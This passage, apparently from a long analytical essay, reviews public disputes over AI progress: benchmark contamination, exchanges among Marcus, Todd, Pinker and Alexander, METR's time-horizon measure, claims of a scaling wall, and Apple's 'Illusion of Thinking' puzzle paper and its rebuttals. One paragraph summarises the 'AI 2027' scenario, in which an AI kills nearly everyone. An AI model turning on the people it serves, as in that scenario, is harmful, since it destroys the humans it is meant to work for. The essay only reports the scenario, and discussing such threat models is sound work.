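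Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorized some of them. Contamination therefore explained a few points of some models' scores, but almost none of the scores of the leading models of the time, which dropped little or not at all.

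School arithmetic is long out of date as a test. MathArena, a more recent project, uses mathematics competitions for strong students and tests models as soon as the organizers release the questions. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues reported that many models did suspiciously well on the 2024 edition of one American competition, judging by human contestants' results on the 2024 and 2025 editions. The doubters were right about the 2024 edition, but the best models also solved most of the 2025 questions. Even this method can't fully rule out memorization, because new questions can resemble old ones, and people found problems online that were very similar to a few of the 2025 questions.

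The cleanest test is a question that nobody has answered before, because no training set can contain the solution. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, as Alexander mentions in an open letter that October. The result also bears on the argument about classes of error. In his reply to Newton, Marcus had listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had come close to robustly solving, and it is hard to keep it on that list after this result.

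### The free version of ChatGPT, 2025

In February 2025 Marcus asked ChatGPT a series of questions and found mistakes in its answers. When he asked for a table of all the US states with their population, area and median household income, it left some states out. He also asked for a column counting the vowels in the name of each Canadian province. He described the enthusiasm about AGI as a case of the madness of crowds.

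The writer Benjamin Todd replied a week later that AI could already do the things Marcus described. Marcus had used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Todd paid $20 a month for o1 and asked it much the same questions. It listed all 50 states and made none of the mistakes Marcus had found.

This was a fair reply as a check of what the best AI could do at the time, which needed only one success for each question. It was a weaker check of reliability because Todd, like Alexander in 2022, retried only questions that another model had failed. He ran out of patience before he got to the Canadian provinces and asked for the vowels in the names of US states instead. He also said the data probably still had some mistakes, as it would with most human assistants.

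Marcus's test was also fair, as a test of the errors most ChatGPT users saw, since most of them used the free version. The problem was treating those errors as a fact about AI in general, nine months after the model's release and when a better one was on sale. Bowman's 2021 advice, to say which model failed and how far it was from the best one, would have prevented most of the argument.

Many of the readers who replied to Todd discussed Marcus himself, which had no bearing on whether o1 could make the table. One said Marcus was usually willing to admit a mistake if nobody attacked him over it. Another had tried three or four times to discuss things with him in good faith and found his answers very frustrating. A third imagined him complaining one day that AI had solved only five of six Millennium Prize Problems, the million-dollar problems that include Navier–Stokes. That is a good joke about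 shifting criteria, but it mocks Marcus for a standard he had not set. Todd said he had been unsure about the post after publishing it and that he and Marcus had since smoothed things over.

### What Steven Pinker expected of GPT models

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker relied on Marcus and Davis's lists rather than making his own, and he has a longer public record of doubts about GPT models than most. That record begins in earnest with a June 2022 exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson wrote that some participants, including Pinker and Marcus, were more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

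Pinker asked whether larger models would stop making the blunders that Marcus and Davis had caught, and whether continuing to find new ones would be moving the goalposts. He answered that whether people think and speak the way GPT-3 does is a separate question from whether making such models bigger is the way to build better AI.

He saw the blunders as one piece of evidence among several on the question about people. GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. Children also need people around them. The hearing children of deaf parents do not pick up speech from radio or television. He argued that scientists who want to know whether a model works like a mind should keep inventing more sensitive tests, and that they cannot settle the matter with a single benchmark fixed in advance. He was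 right about this, and his argument from children's learning holds even if a later model answers all of Marcus's questions.

His doubts about improving AI by scaling it up fared worse. He wrote "Perhaps, though I doubt it" about whether each bigger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before, because he thought huge training sets could at best make up for the lack of a world model. GPT-4 easily answered one of the questions that earlier models had failed, which was how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another.

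Pinker also wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show off, because the program had no way to represent what its user intended. Less than a year later, two lawyers in New York filed a brief that one of them had researched with ChatGPT. It cited court decisions that did not exist, and a judge fined the lawyers. People did soon begin to use these models for such work, but the false citations also supported criticism of the models' reliability.

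In 2023 Pinker noted that the models could not work out that someone alive in the morning and evening had also been alive in the afternoon. He added, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models had no difficulty with such questions.

Alexander and Pinker began to quarrel publicly over this record in September 2026, when Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's posts about the dangers of AI, challenged him to a debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, writing that formal debates with an audience vote are a spectator sport and that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead of who persuades a crowd. According to a Chinese news summary, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he also admitted in the letter that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become.

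Alexander replied on October 6 with an open letter of his own, which went through Pinker's statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023. He wrote that at each stage Pinker seemed to have found it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. He argued that by now people should expect each GPT to be better than the last, since nobody has a compelling reason to place the limit at any particular point.

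That summary is harsher than what Pinker wrote. In 2022 he said "perhaps", and he admitted in the same piece that these networks had already refuted his intuitions about what they could do. Doubting exponential improvement is also different from doubting any improvement. And he had said beforehand that passing Marcus's questions would not convince him that GPT was close to AGI, so he cannot have shifted that criterion later. He considers AGI a meaningless concept because he does not think intelligence is a single quantity. Even so, he doubted that two specific weaknesses would go away quickly, and both did. By Pinker's own standard of verifiable predictions, Alexander did better.

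The record supports Alexander's expectation about the next model more than a forecast about the distant future. Repeated mistaken doubts are a good reason to distrust the next doubt of the same kind, but they don't show that there is no limit, and Alexander accepts that there will eventually be one.

Pinker answered at length in November, this time examining a forecast Alexander had helped to write. "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025, ends in one version with an AI killing nearly everyone. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, observes that its authors had called 2027 the most likely year and that 2027 was about six weeks away. But they meant the most likely year for AI to overtake people, and the passage Pinker quotes at the top of his essay puts the killing in mid-2030.

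## Claims that AI progress has hit a wall, 2022 to 2026

Some critics have gone further than Pinker and said where the limit of language models lies, usually close to the present. Gary Marcus made the best-known claim of this kind in March 2022. It came back in November 2024, when journalists reported that new models were disappointing their developers, and again in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

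### What Marcus wrote in 2022

Marcus wrote in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning* that deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, "may well be approaching a wall". In 2022 he criticized the idea of scaling in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an article in Nautilus. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had found in 2020 that language models got steadily better at predicting text as researchers gave them more data, computation and parameters. Many people expected bigger models to keep getting more capable.

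Marcus objected that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, and that "scaling laws" are only observed trends, which might not last. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits" and perhaps nearing a point of diminishing returns. He gave no date or number that would let a reader check this later.

Marcus cited two papers as evidence. DeepMind's report on Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, showed that size helped less with logical and mathematical reasoning than with other skills. Marcus reported this weakness but left out that Gopher beat earlier models on most of the tasks where DeepMind could compare them, with some of the largest gains in reading comprehension and fact-checking. The other paper, on Google's chatbot model LaMDA, showed that a bigger LaMDA was more fluent but not much more trustworthy. It also showed that LaMDA became safer and more accurate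 when Google trained it further on people's ratings and let it look things up. Marcus left out the improvement from this training and lookup, though later models improved in much the same way.

GPT-4 appeared a year and four days after the essay. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, could complete programming tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and that GPT-4 could complete tasks that take 4 minutes (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on the company's tests of factual accuracy. Truthfulness was one of the qualities on which Marcus had seen scaling falter.

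Marcus began the essay with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus noted that by 2022 deep learning had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton's claim was easier to check than Marcus's because it had a deadline.

### What he later said he had meant

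In December 2024 Marcus was still arguing with the journalist Casey Newton about what AI skeptics believe. He wrote in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out* that no skeptic had ever said there were no gains at all, and that diminishing returns meant current gains were smaller than the early ones.

The 2022 text mostly supports him. It uses the phrase "diminishing returns" in a sentence hedged with "may" and "perhaps", and it contains no claim that models will stop improving, so quoting only the headline overstates his claim.

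But in his reply to Newton, Marcus also describes 2019 to 2022, up to the end of GPT-4's training, as a period of "reliable, rapid progress". His essay had suggested in March 2022 that returns were already diminishing, so by his own later account the warning came too early.

In an interview with Hoffmann, in *Not on the Best Path*, he also said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI (artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI about as broadly capable as a person). The essay does make that argument, but it is separate from the warning about timing. Models could improve quickly for another ten years and still fall short of AGI, so GPT-4 could be evidence against the warning without weakening the claim about AGI.

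The phrase "diminishing returns" is ambiguous. In Kaplan's results, each tenfold increase in computation lowered a model's prediction error by only about a tenth. Returns on computation had therefore been diminishing from the start, and OpenAI chose to scale up anyway. How much models improve in a year also depends on how fast spending grows and whether researchers find better methods. In 2024 Marcus used the phrase to make a stronger claim, that the scaling laws no longer predicted how much models would improve with more data and computation.

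### The reports of November 2024

By then Marcus had better evidence. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, known internally as Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left that year, told Reuters that gains had leveled off from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Marcus pointed out that Sutskever and others saying similar things, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had access to data that he and Newton lacked.

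The reports were right about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a modest improvement for its size. But Nadella had said in November 2024 that a new scaling law was emerging, from letting models work longer on a problem before they answer. OpenAI had shown this method in September 2024 with o1. Marcus cited Nadella as saying that new breakthroughs were needed, but did not mention that Nadella thought one had arrived.

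Marcus's example of a small gain has a similar omission. He noted that Google's new Gemini 2 had scored 35.1 on a benchmark where Gemini 1.5 scored 34.3. At that point Google had released only Flash, the smaller and cheaper version of Gemini 2, and the 34.3 belonged to the larger version of Gemini 1.5. The comparison therefore showed a small model slightly outscoring an older, larger one, and didn't measure how much the larger model had improved.

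Progress did not slow over the following year. METR's estimated task length rose from about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 to more than five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The critics were right that one method was producing smaller gains, but readers who took this as a forecast for AI as a whole were wrong, because the companies had already started on another.

### How METR's time horizon works

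Most benchmarks are little help for comparing models released years apart, because the old model scores close to zero and the new one close to 100. It is hard to tell from those scores what happened in between. In March 2025 METR published the time horizon, a measure meant to avoid this problem.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, and models are usually several times faster than people.

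METR originally found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

h = h₀ × 2^(t/d)

A quantity that doubles every 7 months grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every 3.5 months grows by a factor of 10.8. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so a small error in the doubling time makes a large difference to a forecast.

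The doubling time also depends on which tasks METR includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although both estimates covered mostly the same models. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

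A model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a person can do in two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's times also come from people who are new to each problem, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster. And a computer can score the tasks automatically, which isn't true of most work.

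The figures are least certain for the newest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its tasks could not give reliable figures above 16 hours.

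Witkin goes much further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark tells us almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The tasks are contrived, and METR took its human times from what Witkin calls a small and biased sample of its own peers. This is a serious objection to taking "two hours" literally, but a weaker objection to the trend. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as they should have, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which is possible, since METR mostly guessed the times for the long ones.

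Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but objected, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, to using the time people need as a measure of difficulty. He has a point, since people take minutes to multiply two eight-digit numbers and only a moment to recognize a friend, yet computers could multiply long before they could recognize faces. He also caught enthusiasts going beyond the data. One had predicted from the graph that within twelve months AI would do a reasonable job on most messy mental tasks longer than an hour, though METR had tested mainly tidy programming tasks. Still, model after model does worse as the tasks get longer, which would be hard to explain if human time had nothing to do with difficulty for a machine.

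### GPT-5 and the choice of baseline

GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker what would happen if AI did not get much better.

GPT-5 was indeed a small step up from the models just before it, but a much larger one from GPT-4. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, listed METR's time horizons as they stood then: 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, 1 hour 50 for xAI's Grok 4 and 1 hour 32 for OpenAI's o3. On METR's revised estimates, GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes, which is 1.8 times o3's 121 minutes and 61 times the original GPT-4's 3.5 minutes.

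A critic can accurately quote GPT-5's 1.8-fold gain over o3, and an enthusiast its 61-fold gain over GPT-4. But when GPT-5 was released, o3 was less than four months old and GPT-4 was 29 months old. The gain over o3 was 0.82 of a doubling, or one doubling every 4.5 months. The gain over GPT-4 was 5.9 doublings, or one every 4.9 months. The two rates are similar, and neither shows a slowdown.

OpenAI's model names probably made the progress harder to see. People remembered the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and expected another from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They got one, but OpenAI had released it gradually, through GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

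Some of the disappointment was reasonable. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour time horizon by August, but that this had not happened. Several companies had finished training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, and none had produced a very large jump in capability. Greenblatt still estimated that the time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, which was faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days but slower than the boldest forecasts required.

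A curve in the "AI 2027" scenario reached four hours by the end of 2025 on a stricter version of the measure, which requires 80% success. GPT-5 reached 25 minutes on that version, and one commenter in tdo's thread could not see how any model would do eight times better that year. No model did, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a figure of four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early.

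### The measurements of late 2026

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20, 2026, and tested public models on abilities that matter for AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was shorter, at 89 days, but METR changed its tasks in between, so the difference is not evidence of a slowdown.

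The update also included work that a computer can't easily score, and the models did badly on it. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Part of the reason may be that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This works well in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. A critic could make a much stronger case for a wall from these results than from GPT-5, because the critic could specify the kind of work where progress should lag and explain why.

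Companies' internal data support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents (models that can act on a computer). Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

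Naam concludes, with good evidence, that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters had projected. But growth can fall short of a steep forecast without slowing down, and a success rate that doubles in seven months does not suggest that progress has hit a wall.

At Anthropic, progress may be accelerating. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the speedup to help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that outsiders can't check METR's findings because Anthropic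 redacted the most important evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

### Does AGI need a different approach?

Many people who predict a wall also say what would get past it. Marcus wants hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, and he offered a good deal of evidence for them in 2022. A program built on hand-written rules had just beaten the best deep learning entry by three to one in a competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map every time. His examples of hybrids include AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that won at Go in 2016, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. He also argued that rules are easier to verify than networks and that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form.

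He described to Hoffmann a 1998 experiment that shows the weakness he thinks rules would fix. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. They copied new even numbers well enough but systematically failed on odd ones. A person would have seen at once that the rule was to copy the input. The experiment is solid evidence about those networks and, together with the later examples, makes a reasonable case that hybrids are useful. As with Jurassic-X, it doesn't show that hybrids are necessary, and Lake and Baroni's 2023 result with a standard network is evidence that they aren't.

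According to Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, Yann LeCun thinks deep learning may lead to AGI but language models will not. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on deep learning, favors world models, which learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen next, so that a machine can plan by predicting the results of its actions. His evidence includes V-JEPA 2, which his group at Meta released in 2025. After training on more than a million hours of video and about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could control robot arms to pick up and put down objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is real progress in robotics, but it is weak evidence about whether language models will stall at other tasks.

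LeCun's main argument against language models is that their errors compound. If a model has a chance e of going wrong at each word and can never recover, its chance of getting through n words correctly is (1 − e)^n. With one error per thousand words, a 1,000-word answer would be right 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that models cannot recover is false. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, and they get better results by writing more.

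LeCun wanted machines to spend more effort on harder problems and to plan before acting, but he thought text was an unsuitable medium. Reasoning models do some of this in text, which counts against his argument.

The result is mixed for Marcus. You On AI's *Gary Marcus* quotes him as saying that systems with added reasoning steps and tools "accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI". He is partly right about systems that use tools. When a model writes a program and runs it, the computer follows explicit rules, and the 2022 essay names computer programs as one way of manipulating symbols. But when a reasoning model works without tools, the network produces every step, with no rules built in. Writing out words is not enough to make a system neurosymbolic, or GPT-3 would have qualified too.

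METR gives tools to every model it tests, so its results can't show how much the tools contribute. Marcus's position would be easier to judge if he had said in advance how much a model should be able to do without tools.

### How soon could a new paradigm arrive?

In his essay, Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models can never become AGI, but he denies that AGI must therefore be far away. Current language models are based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Alexander applies Lindy's Law, an informal rule that something that has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. The transformer has lasted nine years, so he expects its successor in about nine more, with a 25% chance that it comes within three.

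These numbers follow from the assumption that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in a paradigm's life. If a paradigm has lasted a years so far and will last T years in total, it will end within the next t years when a/T, the share of its life already over, is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is 1 − a/(a + t), or t/(a + t). With a = 9 and t = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%. If AGI needs a break as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, then a = 16 and the chance within five years is 5/21, or about 24%.

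The formula's only input about AI is a starting date, and its result depends on which date is chosen. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes the reasoning models of 2024, and counting from there gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within eight months. Counting from the multilayer neural networks of 1967 gives a 25% chance within about 20 years. The formula also assumes that today is a random moment, although people are asking the question now because language models have become so successful. It also estimates the chance of any new paradigm, not specifically the one that leads to AGI. If AGI needs two such advances in a row, the chance that both come within three years is well below 25%.

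Alexander answers some objections. Later discoveries may be harder to find than earlier ones, but far more researchers are looking, and he thinks AI will soon add to their number. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he says most of that time went into building bigger models, and companies now have the computers to scale up a new idea quickly.

Alexander also predicts that if scaling ever fails, companies will spend a few confused months trying ideas they already have before progress resumes. Something like this happened in 2024, when reasoning models took over as pretraining slowed. But reasoning models were still language models, trained in a new way. Some readers replied on Astral Codex Ten that the missing piece was continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after release. One cited an argument that a system trained to imitate people cannot be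 converted into one that learns this way. If that is right, companies may have to start again from an earlier point than Alexander expects.

Even so, Alexander's argument works against anyone who goes straight from "this needs a new paradigm" to "this is not worth worrying about". It doesn't show that AGI is close, since the same formula gives an even chance that the next paradigm takes more than nine years and a one-in-four chance that it takes more than 27. Marcus told Hoffmann that a better idea could come "tomorrow or it might take a decade or more", which is close to Alexander's estimate.

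## Apple's "Illusion of Thinking" paper, 2025

Reasoning models had kept AI progress going after the gains from pretraining shrank, so the debate shifted to whether these models really reason. In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published an experiment that quickly became central to that debate.

### The experiment

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted tests that models could not pass from memory. Like the MathArena researchers, they suspected contamination in models' scores on a 2024 American mathematics competition. They turned to four puzzles that they could make harder one piece at a time:

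- Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping. On a single row, n red checkers and n blue ones swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing. A small boat has to carry n actors and their n agents across a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
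- Blocks World. The player rearranges stacked blocks into a given order, moving only the top ones.

The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. They also measured the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The models had to write out every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

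On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds' accuracy fell to about zero. Claude with reasoning solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight.

Two other results surprised the researchers. The models reasoned at greater length as the puzzles got harder, but they began to write less as they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed, although most had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy also collapsed at about the same point when the researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle into the prompt, though they had expected following a method to be much easier than finding one.

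"The Illusion of Thinking" concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning", and cautioned that its puzzles were a narrow slice of reasoning tasks.

### What readers took it to prove

Ruben Hassid, who created an AI tool for writing LinkedIn posts, posted that Apple had "just proved" that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". He added that they "just memorize patterns really well" (quoted in VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?*). The post had 12 million views by the time Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, in which he said the paper's work seemed fine but objected to its presentation.

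The paper contains no such proof. It found that reasoning helped models on puzzles of medium difficulty, and it did not settle how much of their success came from pattern matching. Hassid's memorization explanation is unsupported because the experiment measured where models fail and hardly tested why.

Gary Marcus was only slightly more careful. His post *A knockout blow for LLMs?* called the paper "pretty devastating" to language models. More than 150,000 people read it, according to his follow-up, *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. The Guardian published an adaptation, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, which described the paper as "all but eviscerating" the idea that language models can reason reliably. The word "reliably" keeps this claim much closer to the paper than Hassid's version. But the paper makes no forecast about AGI, while Marcus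 argued in the original post that models that fail a puzzle Herbert Simon solved with a computer in 1957 have only a remote chance of reaching it.

The Guardian's headline compares two different tasks. Marcus had written that a bright and patient seven-year-old can learn Tower of Hanoi, but he conceded that many people make mistakes with eight disks, which take at least 255 moves. A child who solves the puzzle with a few disks has not outdone Claude, which almost always solved it with five.

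Some of the exaggeration began with the paper's title. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's two lead authors, added to it by telling Marcus that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent", which is stronger than the paper's conclusion.

### Answers too long to write and puzzles with no solution

The first objection was that some solutions were too long for the models to output. Lawrence Chan, a METR researcher who reran part of the experiment, pointed out in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025) that none of the models could have written out the solution for 15 or 20 disks. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. If a move takes about ten tokens, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, which fits within Claude's limit, but the solution for 13 takes about 82,000, which does not. Failures beyond that point were not evidence about reasoning, and the Apple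 researchers removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from a later version of the paper.

The token limit can't explain the collapse at seven or eight disks, though, where the list of moves takes only a few thousand tokens. Shojaee and colleagues also replied that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks. A later experiment, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), gave models 30,000 tokens for Tower of Hanoi, and no answer was cut off.

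Chan made a stronger version of the objection after reading the models' outputs. From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list without working through the moves. This could plausibly explain why the reasoning got shorter near the collapse, which the paper had taken as a sign of a fundamental limit. It also means the result depends partly on elicitation, since a different prompt might have gotten the model to work through the moves. Chan reasonably considers it good judgment not to write out a thousand moves by hand, but the model should not have given a wrong list as its answer.

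The second objection was that some of the puzzles were impossible. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but the researchers gave the models those puzzles and marked every attempt as a failure. They later dropped the impossible puzzles and said their finding still held because the models mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. Sukhareva made the same point about three pairs in *On Illusion of Thinking*, which defended the paper against its critics, but called the impossible puzzles the paper's biggest weakness.

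Other critics asked why the models had to work without tools. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, argued that the paper's setup confounded its conclusion, and Chan noted that ChatGPT could already run code. The Apple researchers compared this to a student asking to use software in a mathematics exam, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands. The better test depends on whether the goal is to study what the network does by itself, without tools, or to find out what a customer can get done with them.

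### How small errors compound

The scoring also matters, because one wrong move spoiled an entire answer. LeCun's arithmetic of compounding errors therefore applies: with accuracy p per move and independent mistakes, a model completes m moves with probability p^m. For Tower of Hanoi this gives:

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
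| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right will solve a seven-disk puzzle 88% of the time and a 12-disk puzzle 1.7% of the time. Its accuracy on the whole puzzle collapses even though its error rate per move stays the same. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success.

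Some of the results fit this well. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time. Squaring that gives about 3% for nine disks, or roughly one success in 25 attempts. The paper reports that R1 collapsed at nine disks.

Claude's accuracy fell too suddenly for a constant chance of error on each move to explain. Marcus read the paper's chart as showing that Claude solved the seven-disk puzzle somewhat less than 80% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never. If its score at seven disks was 75%, a constant error rate would give 56% at eight. A constant rate would also put the first mistake at about the same place in any long puzzle, but Claude sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks and went wrong before move 50 with 12. It was making more mistakes per move on the bigger puzzles, perhaps because it had stopped working them out, as Chan observed.

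Compounding errors also cannot explain the failures on River Crossing. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete 11 moves 99% of the time. Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed routine, whereas River Crossing requires searching among many possible moves, most of which don't lead to a solution, so a model can do well on Tower of Hanoi and still fail at River Crossing.

The Apple researchers tested one version of the compounding argument by rerunning R1 without the usual randomness in its choice of words. It collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks, so the randomness was not the cause. Compounding errors could still explain the collapse, because a model with no randomness can still make mistakes, and one mistake is enough to fail.

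This makes the result of the algorithm test less surprising. Chan suggests that the models already knew how to solve Tower of Hanoi and struggled only to repeat the steps hundreds of times. If so, giving them the method again would not help. The researchers tried to answer this by repeating the test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the algorithm they supplied for it is a trial-and-error search that tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends. A model following it still has to find the solution, so the second test does not really separate finding a method from following one.

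### The rebuttal that was a joke

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. The four-page paper raised problems with the output limit, the impossible puzzles and the scoring. "C. Opus" was Claude Opus 4, an AI model, and Alex Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization.

Lawsen had meant the rebuttal as a joke. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes part of his explanation that the "obvious satire" he intended had turned out to be indistinguishable from papers people submit in earnest. The Decoder quotes him calling the experience of going viral "kind of scary". VentureBeat and 9to5Mac (2025) had reported the rebuttal as a real reply. In November 2025, five months later, Shin (2025) had to add a correction to a journal club write-up of *The Illusion of Thinking*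 that had cited the rebuttal as research from Anthropic.

Its central calculation is wrong. It assumes that a model has to write out the whole list of moves again at every step, so that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves:

T ≈ 5(2^n − 1)²

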